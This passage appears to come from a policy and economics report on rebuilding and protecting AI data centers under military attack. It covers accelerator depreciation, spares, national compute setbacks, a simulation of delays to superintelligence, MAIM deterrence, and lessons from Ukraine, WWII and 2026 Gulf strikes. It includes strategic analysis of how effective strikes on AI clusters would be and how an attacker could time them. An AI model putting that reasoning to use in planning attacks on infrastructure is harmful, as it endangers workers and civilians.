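Over six years, the A100's rental price fell by about 18% a year. Its resale price fell faster, by roughly a third a year, which makes sense because a buyer pays for the remaining years of rental income, and fewer remain each year.

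The increases come from a shortage. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that providers had no H100s or B200s left to rent for any term, and that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at rates agreed two or three years earlier. Accelerators are scarcer in China, where the price of five-year-old A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling (James, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, June 2026).

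The shortage may now be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks, and SpaceX's rent cut is another sign of easing. An owner therefore can't count on stored accelerators gaining value just because the B200 did.

Rising prices wouldn't justify idle stock either, because when accelerators are scarce, storing them means giving up high rents. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70% of the time, earned $32,500 in its first year after running costs, or 81% of its price. He expects it to earn about $101,000 over six years, half of that in the first two. Rents in 2023 were unusually high, but an owner who stores new chips always gives up the years when they would earn the most.

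### The dispute over depreciation schedules

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected useful life. According to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025), Alphabet and Microsoft use six years, up from three in 2020. Amazon had also moved to six years but returned to five for some equipment in 2025. Meta lengthened its schedule that year, which cut its depreciation expense by $2.3 billion over nine months.

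The investor Michael Burry argues that these schedules overstate profits. The National Law Review reports his estimate that using a realistic accelerator life of two to three years would reduce the big cloud companies' earnings by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Another critic, Jarc, told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia now releases new chips every year and an accelerator's economic life is closer to one or two years.

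Nvidia replied that its customers choose four to six years because they expect the chips to be useful for that long. According to a December article in Fortune (2025), the research firm Alpine Macro says that software written for new chips can also speed up old ones.

Zeoli cites a US research cluster that had to replace only 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year, so physical wear doesn't settle the matter for the critics. A better-known figure of 9% a year, from Meta, counts interruptions to a training run, most of which ended with a restart rather than a new chip. Zeoli thinks six years is about the right depreciation period, but that charging an equal amount each year is wrong because the chips earn most of their money early.

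Rents for chips in their third year have risen since late 2025, which favors the longer estimates of their economic life over those of one or two years. But rents rose during a shortage, and a surplus would be the first proper test of the depreciation schedules.

The dispute over how long accelerators last hardly affects whether to stockpile them. They lose 17% of their original price each year if they last six years, 33% if they last three, and 50% if they last two. With a 10% annual cost of capital, the break-even value for the reference site's accelerators would be $34 billion, $55 billion or $77 billion a month, respectively, all far above what a month is worth.

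### Chip value and the price of AI output

The cost of getting a given result from AI has been falling much faster than the value of the chips that produce it. In 2026, accelerator rents rose while the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, fell sharply (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

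Better models and software let an accelerator do more work each hour, so the price of each answer can fall while the accelerator earns as much as before. If software cut the accelerator time and price of a task to a quarter, and customers then wanted five times as many tasks, demand for accelerators would rise by 25%. The value of *d* in the stockpile formula should therefore come from accelerator resale prices or rents, not from token prices.

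*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) argues that demand for cheap models whose weights anyone can download keeps older generations of Nvidia chips useful. A company that runs such a model on rented accelerators pays $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if it keeps them fully busy. Ornn sells data on computing prices, so it has an interest in an active market for old chips.

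### Spares that do low-priority work

An owner can avoid most of the cost of idle accelerators by using the spares for jobs that can stop at short notice, such as internal experiments or discounted rentals. Because these spares already have power and cooling, they could take over the training run within weeks of a total loss instead of waiting for a new hall.

The main cost of renting out the spares is the discount that persuades customers to accept the risk of interruption. Suppose a month of the interrupted run is worth $1.2 billion, the displaced work is worth half as much, and the spares save 30 months. At a 2% yearly chance of loss, the benefit is:

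0.02 × 30 × $0.6 billion = $360 million a year

The capacity would rent for about $15 billion a year, so the owner could afford a discount of a little over 2%. Outside customers would probably want a larger one. Running the company's own low-priority jobs instead avoids the need for a discount and, unlike requisition, requires no government order.

Older accelerators can do this work profitably. CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's release, according to *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (Tom's Hardware). Zeoli puts the cash cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, well below what it rents for. But a chip under contract until 2029 can serve as a spare only if the contract lets the owner take it back. Enough A100s to match a gigawatt site's computing capacity would also need more power than the site,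 so old chips suit a partial reserve.

The right to use other companies' spare capacity may be getting cheaper. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. The owner of a large cluster could pay these startups for first refusal on the servers. But a few startups are unlikely to have enough to replace a gigawatt site, and the surplus could be gone by the time the owner needs it.

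### Rotating stock

In a rotating stockpile, the owner uses the oldest spares in the next building project and replaces them with new ones. This works well for transformers and switchgear. A company that builds a campus every year can order its transformers a year early, keep them in a warehouse away from its other sites, and install them when the next order arrives. It never has to sell a spare, and its main extra cost is that of tying up capital for a year, about $31 million on a $312 million order.

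Rotation stops accelerators from becoming obsolete in storage, but the owner always has $23 billion of new chips sitting idle. Selling the old ones can also be difficult. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *The Second Contract* that operators rarely move a rack once it is installed, and that loan agreements at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid them to sell the servers in the ordinary course of business. Owners without such loans can sell more freely, and a dedicated market for used H100s and A100s opened in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

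### Reserved factory slots and standard designs

An owner can reserve a place in a factory's schedule instead of buying a finished transformer. If the reference site lost only its power connection, a reservation could save as much time as a spare, because the transformer would still arrive before the switchgear.

Suppose the manufacturer wants a deposit of 10%, or $31 million, and lets the owner move the slot back each year. The owner's only yearly cost is then the cost of capital on the deposit, about $3 million, and the break-even value of a month is about $8 million. If the owner forfeits the deposit every year, the break-even value rises to $78 million, not much less than for owning the transformers. The arrangement is therefore cheapest for a company that can use each slot for its next campus if no disaster happens.

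The contract also has to hold during a shortage. Foley recommends that supply agreements set out capacity reservations, delivery windows, remedies for delay, and who gets priority when equipment runs short. If the reserved slot is at a foreign factory, that country's government might also claim the output.

Standard designs let each spare or slot serve more campuses. If five campuses use the same transformer, one set of spares can protect them all. If each has an independent 2% chance of needing the set in a given year, the chance that at least one will need it is nearly 10%, so the break-even value falls from $101 million to about $21 million. Campuses that connect at different voltages could not share spares this way, and an owner usually has to accept the local grid's voltage. If a war hit several campuses at once, the set would cover only one of them.

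Standardizing at the design stage costs little, perhaps the extra price of a somewhat larger transformer than a site needs. It would also make it easier for a company to exchange spares with utilities, whose shared reserves mostly serve their own members.

### Empty halls and chips without power

A spare hall with power and cooling but no accelerators would avoid the longest waits after a total loss. At the reference site, everything except the IT hardware costs about $11 billion. Keeping an empty duplicate would cost $1.65 billion a year if it loses 5% of its value annually and capital costs 10%. The owner could fill it with new accelerators in about 6 months instead of rebuilding in 31, saving 25 months. The break-even value is $3.3 billion a month.

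That is too expensive for one site at a rental value of $1.2 billion. If five campuses shared the hall, the figure would fall to about $690 million, and the hall might be worth having. It is still a much cheaper reserve than a warehouse of accelerators.

However, companies are short of these halls. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power. An owner in that position would find it hard to leave a powered hall empty for years. A more realistic plan is to finish the halls at each new campus a few months before the accelerators arrive, so that one is often ready to take over the work of a lost site.

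Accelerators idle for lack of power are also an unplanned stockpile. Their owners might sell or lend them cheaply to an operator whose accelerators burned but whose data hall survived.

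## Estimating how far a whole country is set back

The reference site holds about 3% of America's accelerators, so its loss alone would barely set the country back. Losing most of the national fleet would set it back more, but by less time than the size of the loss suggests, because most accelerators are new. At the current growth rate, half of all AI computing capacity is less than nine months old. A year after losing half its capacity, a country that kept building on schedule would be about three months behind its original path. A long interruption to building would set it back further.

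### Converting a lost share into months

Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every *d* months and it loses a fraction *f*. The share left is 1 − *f*. Getting back to the old level takes *k* doublings, where (1 − *f*) × 2^*k* = 1. Solving for *k* and multiplying by *d* gives:

setback = *d* × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*))

A country's setback is measured in months behind its earlier path of capacity growth, which is not the same as months of delay to an AI milestone. Losing 50% of its capacity sets a country back one doubling, and losing 90% sets it back 3.3 doublings.

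The best current value for *d* is nine months, Epoch AI's doubling time for quarterly accelerator sales. If sales grow steadily, the total grows at the same rate. The table compares this with Epoch AI's longer-run figure and two one-year figures from its *Data Insights*.

| What grew | Growth a year | Doubling time | Setback, 50% lost | Setback, 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly sales since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 9 months | 30 months |
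| Capacity over the latest year | 2.6× | 8.7 months | 9 months | 29 months |
| Total capacity since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | 7 months | 23 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | 5.5 months | 5 months | 18 months |

The last row accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as processing speed. It may be the better guide if AI agents do much of the research.

These are world figures, and capacity inside China seems to grow more slowly. The Institute for Progress's forecasts imply a rise from about 3.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 to 6 million by the end of 2027, a doubling time of roughly 19 months. Losing half its capacity would set China back about 19 months, twice as long as the same proportional loss would set back a country growing at the world rate.

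### If new accelerators keep arriving

The formula assumes that growth after the loss is proportional to what survived, as it might be if the remaining clusters had to earn the money for new ones. Factories that were not damaged work from their own order books, however. If they keep to the old schedule, the missing capacity is a fixed amount that matters less and less as the total grows. After *t* months the country is behind by:

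*d* × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f* × 2^(−*t*/*d*)))

The next table uses a nine-month doubling time and adds two cases in which building slows. In one, no new capacity opens for 12 months, and then the old schedule resumes a year late. In the other, new capacity opens at half the planned rate indefinitely. All figures are in months behind the original path.

| Time since the loss | 50% lost, building on schedule | 90% lost, building on schedule | 90% lost, 12-month pause | 90% lost, half the planned building |
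|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 42 | 14 |
| 2 years | 1 | 2 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 years | Less than 1 | 1 | 14 | 10 |

If building stays on schedule, the setback from even a 90% loss almost disappears after three years. After the 12-month pause, the country stays 12 months behind unless it later builds faster than planned. Halving construction also leaves a lasting gap, which settles at nine months. If only a share *s* of the planned capacity gets built, the gap settles at *d* × log₂(1 ÷ *s*). At a tenth of the planned rate, it would be 30 months.

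These results depend on fast growth continuing. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, though the slowdown is not statistically significant. If the doubling time lengthened to 18 months, a country that lost 90% and built on schedule would still be 22 months behind after a year, instead of 6.

### A simulation of national losses

A 2026 simulation estimates how long lost computing would delay superintelligence in the United States or China. It starts with the amount of *effective compute* needed to train a model that reaches a given milestone. Effective compute is raw computing adjusted for better software. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed for the same result, each accelerator counts double.

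The simulation takes the worldwide growth in computing from a published forecast and divides the total between countries. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the loss, because the simulation assumes that the United States will have restricted imports, smuggling and foreign rentals. A separate model estimates how much computing improves algorithms, since researchers need accelerators to run experiments and, increasingly, the AI systems that help them. The author then removes some of the computing and compares the date of the milestone with and without the loss.

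The runs differ in what the country loses:

- If it loses 50% to 90% of its installed capacity once, the delay is small, because new accelerators soon outnumber the lost ones.
- If it loses chip production instead, the longest delay is nearly ten times as great. The effect shrinks once the country has already installed most of the accelerators it needs.
- Losing both at once does not lengthen the longest delay much, but the effect remains large until later in development.
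- The greatest delays come when the country also keeps losing 90% of its new capacity every month.

The growth formula explains most of this pattern. Destroying accelerators removes a fixed amount, while lost production lowers *s* until production recovers.

The overall estimate in one analysis is a delay of roughly one to five years, and no more than three if the loss comes in the last year before superintelligence. The delay could exceed five years. In a scenario from the same analysis that cut the leading company's present and future computing by 90% and also removed chip production, an early loss caused a delay of about seven and a half years, while a loss just before the final training run would have finished caused one of about six months.

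Timing is a problem for deterrence because losing AI clusters delays a project most when superintelligence is still far off, which is also when a government would have the least evidence that its rival was close to building it.

### Giving the surviving accelerators to one project

The simulation also tests a government response in which the leading company receives nine-tenths of the surviving accelerators and of all new ones, and uses them only for research and training. This almost cancels the delay from a single loss of both installed capacity and chip production. After a smaller loss, the leading project can end up with more computing power than it had before.

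Figures for late 2025 support the claim that a country could lose most of its accelerators and still give its leading project more computing than before. The United States had about 15 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI used roughly 870,000 of them for research and training. If the country had lost 90% of its total, 1.5 million would have survived. Giving nine-tenths of those to OpenAI would have provided 1.35 million, about 55% more than it had used for this work before. At the same nine-tenths share, the country would have to lose about 94% of its total before its leading project was worse off.

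The calculation works because most of the world's AI capacity is probably used for other things, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. The calculation is still too optimistic, because many of the surviving accelerators would not suit a large training run. Other American AI companies would also have to stop their own research, some of which might have produced the next advance, and the country would lose most of its AI services.

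China would probably gain less from concentrating its smaller, more mixed fleet, though its government could do so faster.

### Whether construction would continue

The favorable columns in the table and most of the simulation's results assume that the country keeps building on schedule. In the simulation, the government spends whatever that takes. The simulation's author expects private investors and insurers to pull back after an attack, and notes that the government might not make up the difference.

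According to CNAS (2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. That is comparable to the US defense budget. Epoch AI calculated in June that these companies' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then depend more on lenders, who could withdraw soon after an attack.

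Ordinary incentives might not bring investors back. In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, losing typical state tax breaks costs a US data center about 60% as much as a one-year delay. So if investors expected attacks to delay a project by a year, the government would have to offer considerably more than the usual tax breaks to compensate them. In Carnegie's comparison of countries, the UAE drops to fourth if war delays projects there by a year and a half.

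The Gulf war offers weak evidence on funding and supplies. RealClearWire's *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Meta paused work on part of an undersea cable. A gas company executive warned of a short-term helium shortage, and South Korea began investigating 14 chipmaking materials for which it relies heavily on the Middle East. But TSMC did not expect a significant effect on its operations at the time, and world accelerator sales kept rising through the year. A war in which the United States or Taiwan was attacked would test funding and supplies much more severely.

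### Transformer and construction lead times

The simulation's stated inputs don't include lead times for transformers, switchgear or buildings. The simulation takes the growth of computing from a forecast, so it accounts for these delays only to the extent that the forecast does. This omission matters a great deal in some cases and less in others.

If a country loses many clusters but its unfinished campuses, factories and power grid are intact, it regains its old capacity without rebuilding any destroyed site. Developers have already ordered transformers for the unfinished campuses, and new accelerators can be installed there as each campus opens. The 31 months needed to rebuild the reference site therefore do not delay the country's recovery. Long lead times mainly prevent it from building faster than planned.

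Building faster would be difficult anyway, because chip manufacturing is becoming the binding constraint on new AI computing, according to CNAS. Half of the American fleet in late 2026 is about 15 million H100-equivalents, or nearly eight months of Nvidia's entire 2026 output. Running them would take about 16 gigawatts at the reference site's efficiency. They would need only about 2.5% of the US supply of grid transformers that the Johns Hopkins model projects for 2030, though a larger share of the biggest units. Accelerators may therefore limit a rapid national rebuild more than transformers do, even though transformers usually take longest at a single site.

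The simulation is much too optimistic if the same war damages the power grid. Utilities would urgently need transformers, breakers and electricians, and a government might send them equipment meant for new data centers. New accelerators would then arrive without powered halls to run them in. If that stopped campuses from opening for a year, the country would lose the full year on top of the damage to its existing clusters, as in the table's pause column. A better simulation would limit each month's new capacity to the smaller of the accelerators delivered and the space ready in powered halls.

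### Whether software progress slows too

A company that loses accelerators keeps its finished models, but its future training and its search for better algorithms slow down. In a related model, cutting a leading company's research computing to a tenth, and keeping it there, would make AI progress an estimated six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

The slowdown is less than tenfold because better software makes up for some of the missing hardware. In a simplified version of the model, progress slows by a factor of:

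*N* = (*ρ* × 10^*β*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

Here *ρ* is how many times slower software research goes with a tenth of the computing, and *β* is how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If *ρ* is 4 and *β* is 1 (both invented), *N* is about 6.3. With *ρ* still at 4, the slowdown would range from fourfold, if improvements never became harder to find (*β* = 0), to nearly tenfold, if they became so hard to find that software could not compensate for the lost computing.

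The cut in capacity might be temporary. A country that lost 90% of its capacity but kept building on schedule would return to its old level in about eight months. Even if progress were six times slower during those eight months, the country would lose about seven months of work at the old pace, plus any gains from the growth it missed.

The sixfold figure is uncertain because nobody has measured its main inputs well. It depends on the current speed of software progress and on how much that progress relies on experiments, which the modelers estimated by polling AI researchers. A loss of accelerators would matter less if AI systems can find improvements with few experiments, and more if an important advance required training a new AI system from scratch, which the modelers left out by treating all training as one continuous run.

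### Whether the delay is long enough to deter

The case for MAIM assumes that AI infrastructure is slow to replace, and the lead times for a single American site support this. But a country can make up for a lost site with clusters it was already building, so its delay may be short even if the site's owner takes a long time to recover.

The national delay would be long only if lost chip production, a damaged grid, frightened investors or further attacks also held back new capacity, and if the surviving accelerators were hard to combine. Anyone who expects a short delay has to assume the opposite, including that the government would keep paying for clusters that an enemy had shown it could destroy.

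Delaney points out that the United States might carry on in hardened underground data centers or spread its training across many sites, but also that hardening would take a lot of time and money, which could let China catch up. Protecting its clusters could therefore delay a state even if it lost few of them.

According to the simulation paper, attacks on computing could delay a determined state but could not hold it back indefinitely. The delay could still be long enough for MAIM, because most of the paper's one-to-five-year range is well above Delaney's six-month threshold. A single loss of installed capacity causes a delay closer to that threshold. In the growth table, a country that loses 90% of its capacity and builds on schedule is six months behind after one year and two months behind after two years. If it also gives its surviving accelerators to one project, that project's delay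 might fall below six months or disappear.

How much a delay matters also depends on the rival's position. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that the most plausible route to AI dominance is fully automated AI research, in which each advance speeds up the next. If so, gaining or losing a lead of a few months could be decisive. But very fast software progress would also help the damaged country recover with fewer accelerators. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which might keep it competitive without any attack.

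The two countries' chip supplies also overlap. China relies partly on smuggled Nvidia accelerators, so cutting off Taiwanese production to slow the United States would slow China as well.

Even a delay of several years would achieve little unless governments used it to negotiate limits on AI or work carefully on making it safe. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that MAIM as first proposed is unlikely to be an effective or stable deterrent. The simulation's author adds that an attack could make the delay it caused less useful, because the damaged state would probably put its AI projects under military control and treat the attacker as an immediate threat. Negotiation and careful safety work would then be harder than before the attack.

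## Deciding whether to rebuild while strikes may recur

The 31-month estimate for rebuilding the reference site assumes no further attacks. If strikes continue, the owner should usually order the equipment with the longest delivery times at once, store it elsewhere until crews can install it quickly, and repair cheap parts before rebuilding expensive ones. Replacing the whole campus in place is rarely worth the cost if strikes are likely to destroy it every year or two.

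The owner has five main options and can combine them.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild in place | Keeps the grid connection, permits and surviving equipment | The attacker has already reached the site |
| Rebuild elsewhere | May be out of the attacker's reach | A new US site waits four years on average for power |
| Split into smaller sites | Each strike destroys less | Slower training, more substations and staff |
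| Protect the new site | Fewer strikes do serious damage | Extra money and construction time |
| Wait for a settlement | Risks no new equipment or workers | Loses the cluster's work every month |

### The chance of finishing before the next strike

Suppose damaging strikes come at random, at an average rate of *r* a month, and rebuilding takes *T* months. The chance of finishing untouched is:

*P* = e^(−*rT*)

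If every strike means starting over, the average time to finish is (e^(*rT*) − 1) ÷ *r*. The table shows both values for a 6-month and a 24-month rebuild.

| Average gap between strikes | Chance of finishing, 6 months | Chance of finishing, 24 months | Average time to finish, 6 months | Average time to finish, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 78% | 37% | 7 months | 41 months |
| 12 months | 61% | 14% | 8 months | 77 months |
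| 6 months | 37% | 2% | 10 months | 27 years |

Short lead times therefore matter much more under repeated attack than in peacetime. With one strike a year on average, the 24-month rebuild takes about ten times as long to finish as the 6-month one, even though it needs only four times as many months of work.

Few strikes destroy everything, so the last two columns are pessimistic. The strike rate is also hard to estimate. Amazon's Bahrain operation was damaged again around the end of March 2026, and satellite images showed damage to two of its data centers there in July, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Two further strikes in the nine months after March 1 give a rate of about 0.22 a month. At that rate, a 6-month rebuild would have a 26% chance of finishing without being hit, and a 24-month rebuild less than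 1%. But Bahrain was among the worst-hit places, so this rate overstates the risk for a typical site in the region.

### Time on site and time in the factory

*T* should count only the months in which a strike would destroy the new work. A transformer on order is safe from attacks on the site while it is still in a distant factory.

If the reference site has lost only its power connection, restoring it takes 31 months, of which 29 are spent waiting for transformers and 2 on installation. With an average of one strike a year, the site has an 8% chance of avoiding a strike for all 31 months, but an 85% chance of avoiding one during the 2 months of installation. The surviving accelerators are at greater risk than the new transformers because they would sit in the halls for the whole wait. An owner who expects more strikes should therefore start looking for another hall for the accelerators immediately.

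By the same reasoning, the owner can delay construction after a total loss without delaying the reopening. In the middle estimates, the halls are finished about 5 months before the transformers are installed. The owner can order the transformers and use those 5 months to see whether a ceasefire holds before starting construction. If the war drags on, another buyer would probably take the transformers.

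A rebuilt site also has to run long enough to repay its cost. At the rental value of $1.2 billion a month, the reference site would take about 28 months to cover a $34 billion rebuild, ignoring running costs. If a strike destroyed it every 12 months on average, it would earn back less than half of that cost. New transformers and switchgear would cost about $462 million, which the site would earn back in less than two weeks of operation. An owner can therefore sensibly repair a power connection several times even when strikes are too frequent to justify rebuilding the halls and buying new accelerators.

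### Splitting and protecting the site

How much splitting helps depends on whether the attacker can make more strikes when there are more sites. Suppose the owner replaces one campus with five 200-megawatt sites, each taking 24 months to build. If the attacker can still make only one damaging strike a year in total, each site is hit once every five years on average, and its chance of finishing rises from 14% to 67%. If the attacker can hit all five once a year, each site's chance stays at 14%, though the chance that at least one finishes is about 52% if the strikes are independent.

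Smaller sites can often connect at lower voltages, where spares are easier to find, but a training run spread across several sites may be slower.

Protection lowers *r*. Because the formula depends on *r* multiplied by *T*, stopping half the damaging strikes helps as much as halving the construction time on site. Protection that stopped half the strikes but doubled that time would gain nothing.

The estimated cost of protection depends on what it has to withstand. Fattah and colleagues put the added cost of perimeter walls and server shielding at 5% to 7%, citing a company that sells blast-proof panels. For the $11 billion of the reference site that isn't IT hardware, that comes to $550 million to $770 million. Building underground costs about twice as much as building on the surface, according to Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, which draws on prices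 from the bunker company Survival Condo. A concrete shelter the size of a city block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. The accelerators inside would cost far more, so construction time may matter more than money. Underground halls still need power from outside and somewhere to release their heat, so the owner would want spares for the equipment on the surface.

### Repairs to Ukraine's power grid

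Ukraine has been repairing its grid under attack since October 2022, longer than any other country in recent times. A 2023 assessment by the UN Development Programme and the World Bank found that strikes had damaged or destroyed 42 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in government-held territory. The grid kept working because engineers could route power around damaged substations and Ukraine had far more generating capacity than it needed.

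Repeated strikes used up that reserve. The International Energy Agency estimated that by the summer of 2024 Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its prewar generating capacity to destruction, damage or occupation. After that, a strike that the grid might have absorbed in 2022 could cause long blackouts.

In November 2026 Russia cut power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv, and strikes damaged ten facilities of the energy company DTEK in the region in one week. Repairs took four days, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*. That is the time it took to reconnect customers, which often means patching lines or rerouting power, and it is a poor guide to how long it takes to replace a large transformer. Mukhina's *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (2026) reports that repeat strikes were damaging equipment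 before crews had finished fixing it.

Foreign donations have replaced some of Ukraine's losses. In early 2023, Lithuania's grid operator gave Ukraine a large transformer. It worked on Ukraine's grid because both countries inherited 330-kilovolt lines from the Soviet Union, whereas most of Europe uses 220 and 400 kilovolts. A private AI company would have the same difficulty finding a compatible transformer, and donors would be much less sympathetic.

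Ukraine protects its equipment in layers: sandbags and wire cages full of stone against fragments, concrete shelters against drones, and much heavier structures against missiles. This protection takes years to build, and Mukhina reports that only a third of the country's transformers are shielded. Helme (2026) reports in *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system* that Ukraine had completed 47% of its winter resilience plans by September 1 and still faced a 300-megawatt gap in its power supply.

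The country has also spread out its power supply by placing small gas engines and batteries near the towns they serve. In 2025 DTEK opened 200 megawatts of batteries at six separate sites. An AI company could copy this approach more easily for serving customers than for training models.

Ukraine could never realistically wait for peace before rebuilding, because people need heat and water every winter. Popova (2026) notes in *The winter war* that on September 23 Russia's foreign minister again rejected a proposal to stop fighting along the current front line. Unlike Ukraine, an AI company can wait to rebuild or leave the country.

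Ukraine's experience with reserves is probably the part that applies best to AI clusters. One set of spare transformers can restore power to a site once. If a new set takes 29 months to arrive and strikes come once a year on average, the chance of restocking before the next strike is only 9%. The estimated recovery time should therefore rise with each strike unless the owner has several sets or a steady supply.

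### German synthetic fuel plants in 1944 and 1945

Germany's synthetic fuel industry is a closer match in one respect, because it consisted of a few huge, complicated plants that made fuel from coal. Allied bombers began sustained attacks on the plants in May 1944. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of the bombing's results, examined plant records and questioned managers in 1945.

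The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that Germany's synthetic fuel plants produced an average of 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began, 107,000 tons in June 1944 and 17,000 in September. Output fell even though Germany gave repairs priority over almost everything else and put as many as 350,000 people to work on repair, dispersal and underground construction. Many of these workers were forced laborers, whom a lawful recovery plan could not use.

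At Leuna, the largest plant, new attacks repeatedly undid repairs. Bombers stopped production on May 12, and several thousand workers had part of the plant running again in about ten days. A second attack on May 28 stopped production until June 3. Output reached 75% of capacity in early July before a third attack stopped production for two days. Attacks from late July onward kept the plant shut until mid-October. Over the whole period of 22 attacks, Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity.

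The formula gives a similar result. Twenty-two attacks in about 11 months is about two a month. At that rate, a partial repair that takes ten days has about an even chance of being finished before the next attack, but a repair that takes the five or six weeks needed to approach full output has only about an 8% chance. Fast repairs repeatedly restarted the plant but restored little of its production.

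However, the survey found that the Allies timed their attacks, bombing the plants again as soon as they returned to production. An attacker who watches and waits may let the owner finish every rebuild and then destroy it. In that case, *P* is close to 100% but the rebuild is still worthless. The owner should then plan around how long the site will work after reopening, and restore capacity a little at a time instead of all at once.

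Germany had not finished dispersing and burying its fuel production when World War II ended. But synthetic fuel plants were harder to divide than data centers, whose halls are built as separate blocks. The Allies were also fighting a total war, with thousands of bombers, against an enemy without nuclear weapons. A state considering repeated strikes on the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons, would face far greater danger.

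### Insurance, lenders and government guarantees

An owner who decides to rebuild may be unable to insure the work. Standard commercial property policies typically exclude war and terrorism, according to Lockton's *Physical damage and business interruption*, so companies need specialist cover. A sabotage and terrorism policy may not pay if nobody can establish a political motive. Political violence insurance covers more, including war-like events.

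The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, but it applies only to acts that the government certifies. For property losses, the government cannot certify acts that are part of a war declared by Congress. After an undeclared strike by a foreign state, the owner might have to wait for a political decision before knowing whether the policy would pay.

Specialist insurance became scarce in the Gulf within weeks. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the annual price of $100 million of war and terrorism insurance rose from $250,000 before the conflict to $5 million by April (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). The most a developer could buy for a single data center fell from $3 billion to about $100 million. The old limit would cover 9% of the reference site's cost, and the new one would cover 0.3%.

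The premium also gives a rough market estimate of the risk. If insurers charged 5% a year and expected only to break even, they put the chance of a total loss at about 5% a year, which would give a 24-month rebuild about a 90% chance of avoiding one. Insurers want a profit, so they probably thought the risk was lower. This estimate is far lower than Bahrain's record suggests, partly because it counts only total losses and partly because the premium also applies to hotels and offices. The low limit on data centers suggests that insurers had little confidence in that rate for a large one.

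Amazon can absorb losses that would ruin a smaller company. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* reports that credits to its Gulf customers cost about $150 million. Haranas reports that Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. But much of the AI industry builds with borrowed money, and lenders usually require insurance on the property that secures a loan. Without that insurance, the owner would need a parent company or a government to guarantee the loan.

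Governments offer such promises, though on a much smaller scale. The World Bank Group's guarantee agency has insured investments in wartime Ukraine, including about $9 million for an industrial park in Lviv. At a 5% yearly risk of total loss, guaranteeing the reference site would cost a government an expected $1.7 billion a year. The government could reasonably attach conditions, such as requiring smaller sites or a set of spares, to avoid paying for the same campus twice.

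### Protecting the people who rebuild

Repair crews work at sites that have already been hit and may be hit again. By late 2025, Ukraine's energy ministry had counted about 160 energy workers killed since the 2022 invasion. A campus under construction puts thousands of people in one place. Fattah and colleagues report that state-backed firms in the UAE kept building the Abu Dhabi campus at the peak of the war, with added measures to protect workers.

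Safety measures lengthen the schedule. If alarms stopped work for 2 hours of every 10-hour shift (an invented figure), a 24-month job would take 30 months. With one strike a year on average, the chance of finishing without being hit would fall from 14% to 8%. Using factory-built modules would put fewer people at risk. An owner should expect some contractors to refuse the job, and should not count on crews whose government might order them home.

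### Decisions in the Gulf since March 2026

Amazon is the only company known to have had to decide whether to rebuild destroyed cloud sites. Besides replacing its damaged equipment in the UAE, it has, according to Fattah and colleagues, committed up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028. It has therefore spread its investment within the region instead of leaving.

The UAE had barely begun a planned 5-gigawatt campus on a single site in Abu Dhabi when the strikes came. Officials then began revising the plan and will now probably spread most of the capacity over several locations, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed people. Officials are also considering underground halls, with the most sensitive data inside mountains, as well as air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and extra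 backup power and cooling.

The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection. Its first 200 megawatts were due by the end of 2026. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said the work was going ahead as planned. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final decision or how the changes would affect cost and timing.

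These choices fit early predictions. In March 2026, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* reported that analysts expected the UAE to keep investing but perhaps to look abroad for sites. The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf’s grand AI plans* likewise argued that the Gulf states would continue with their plans because they see AI as central to their economies after oil.

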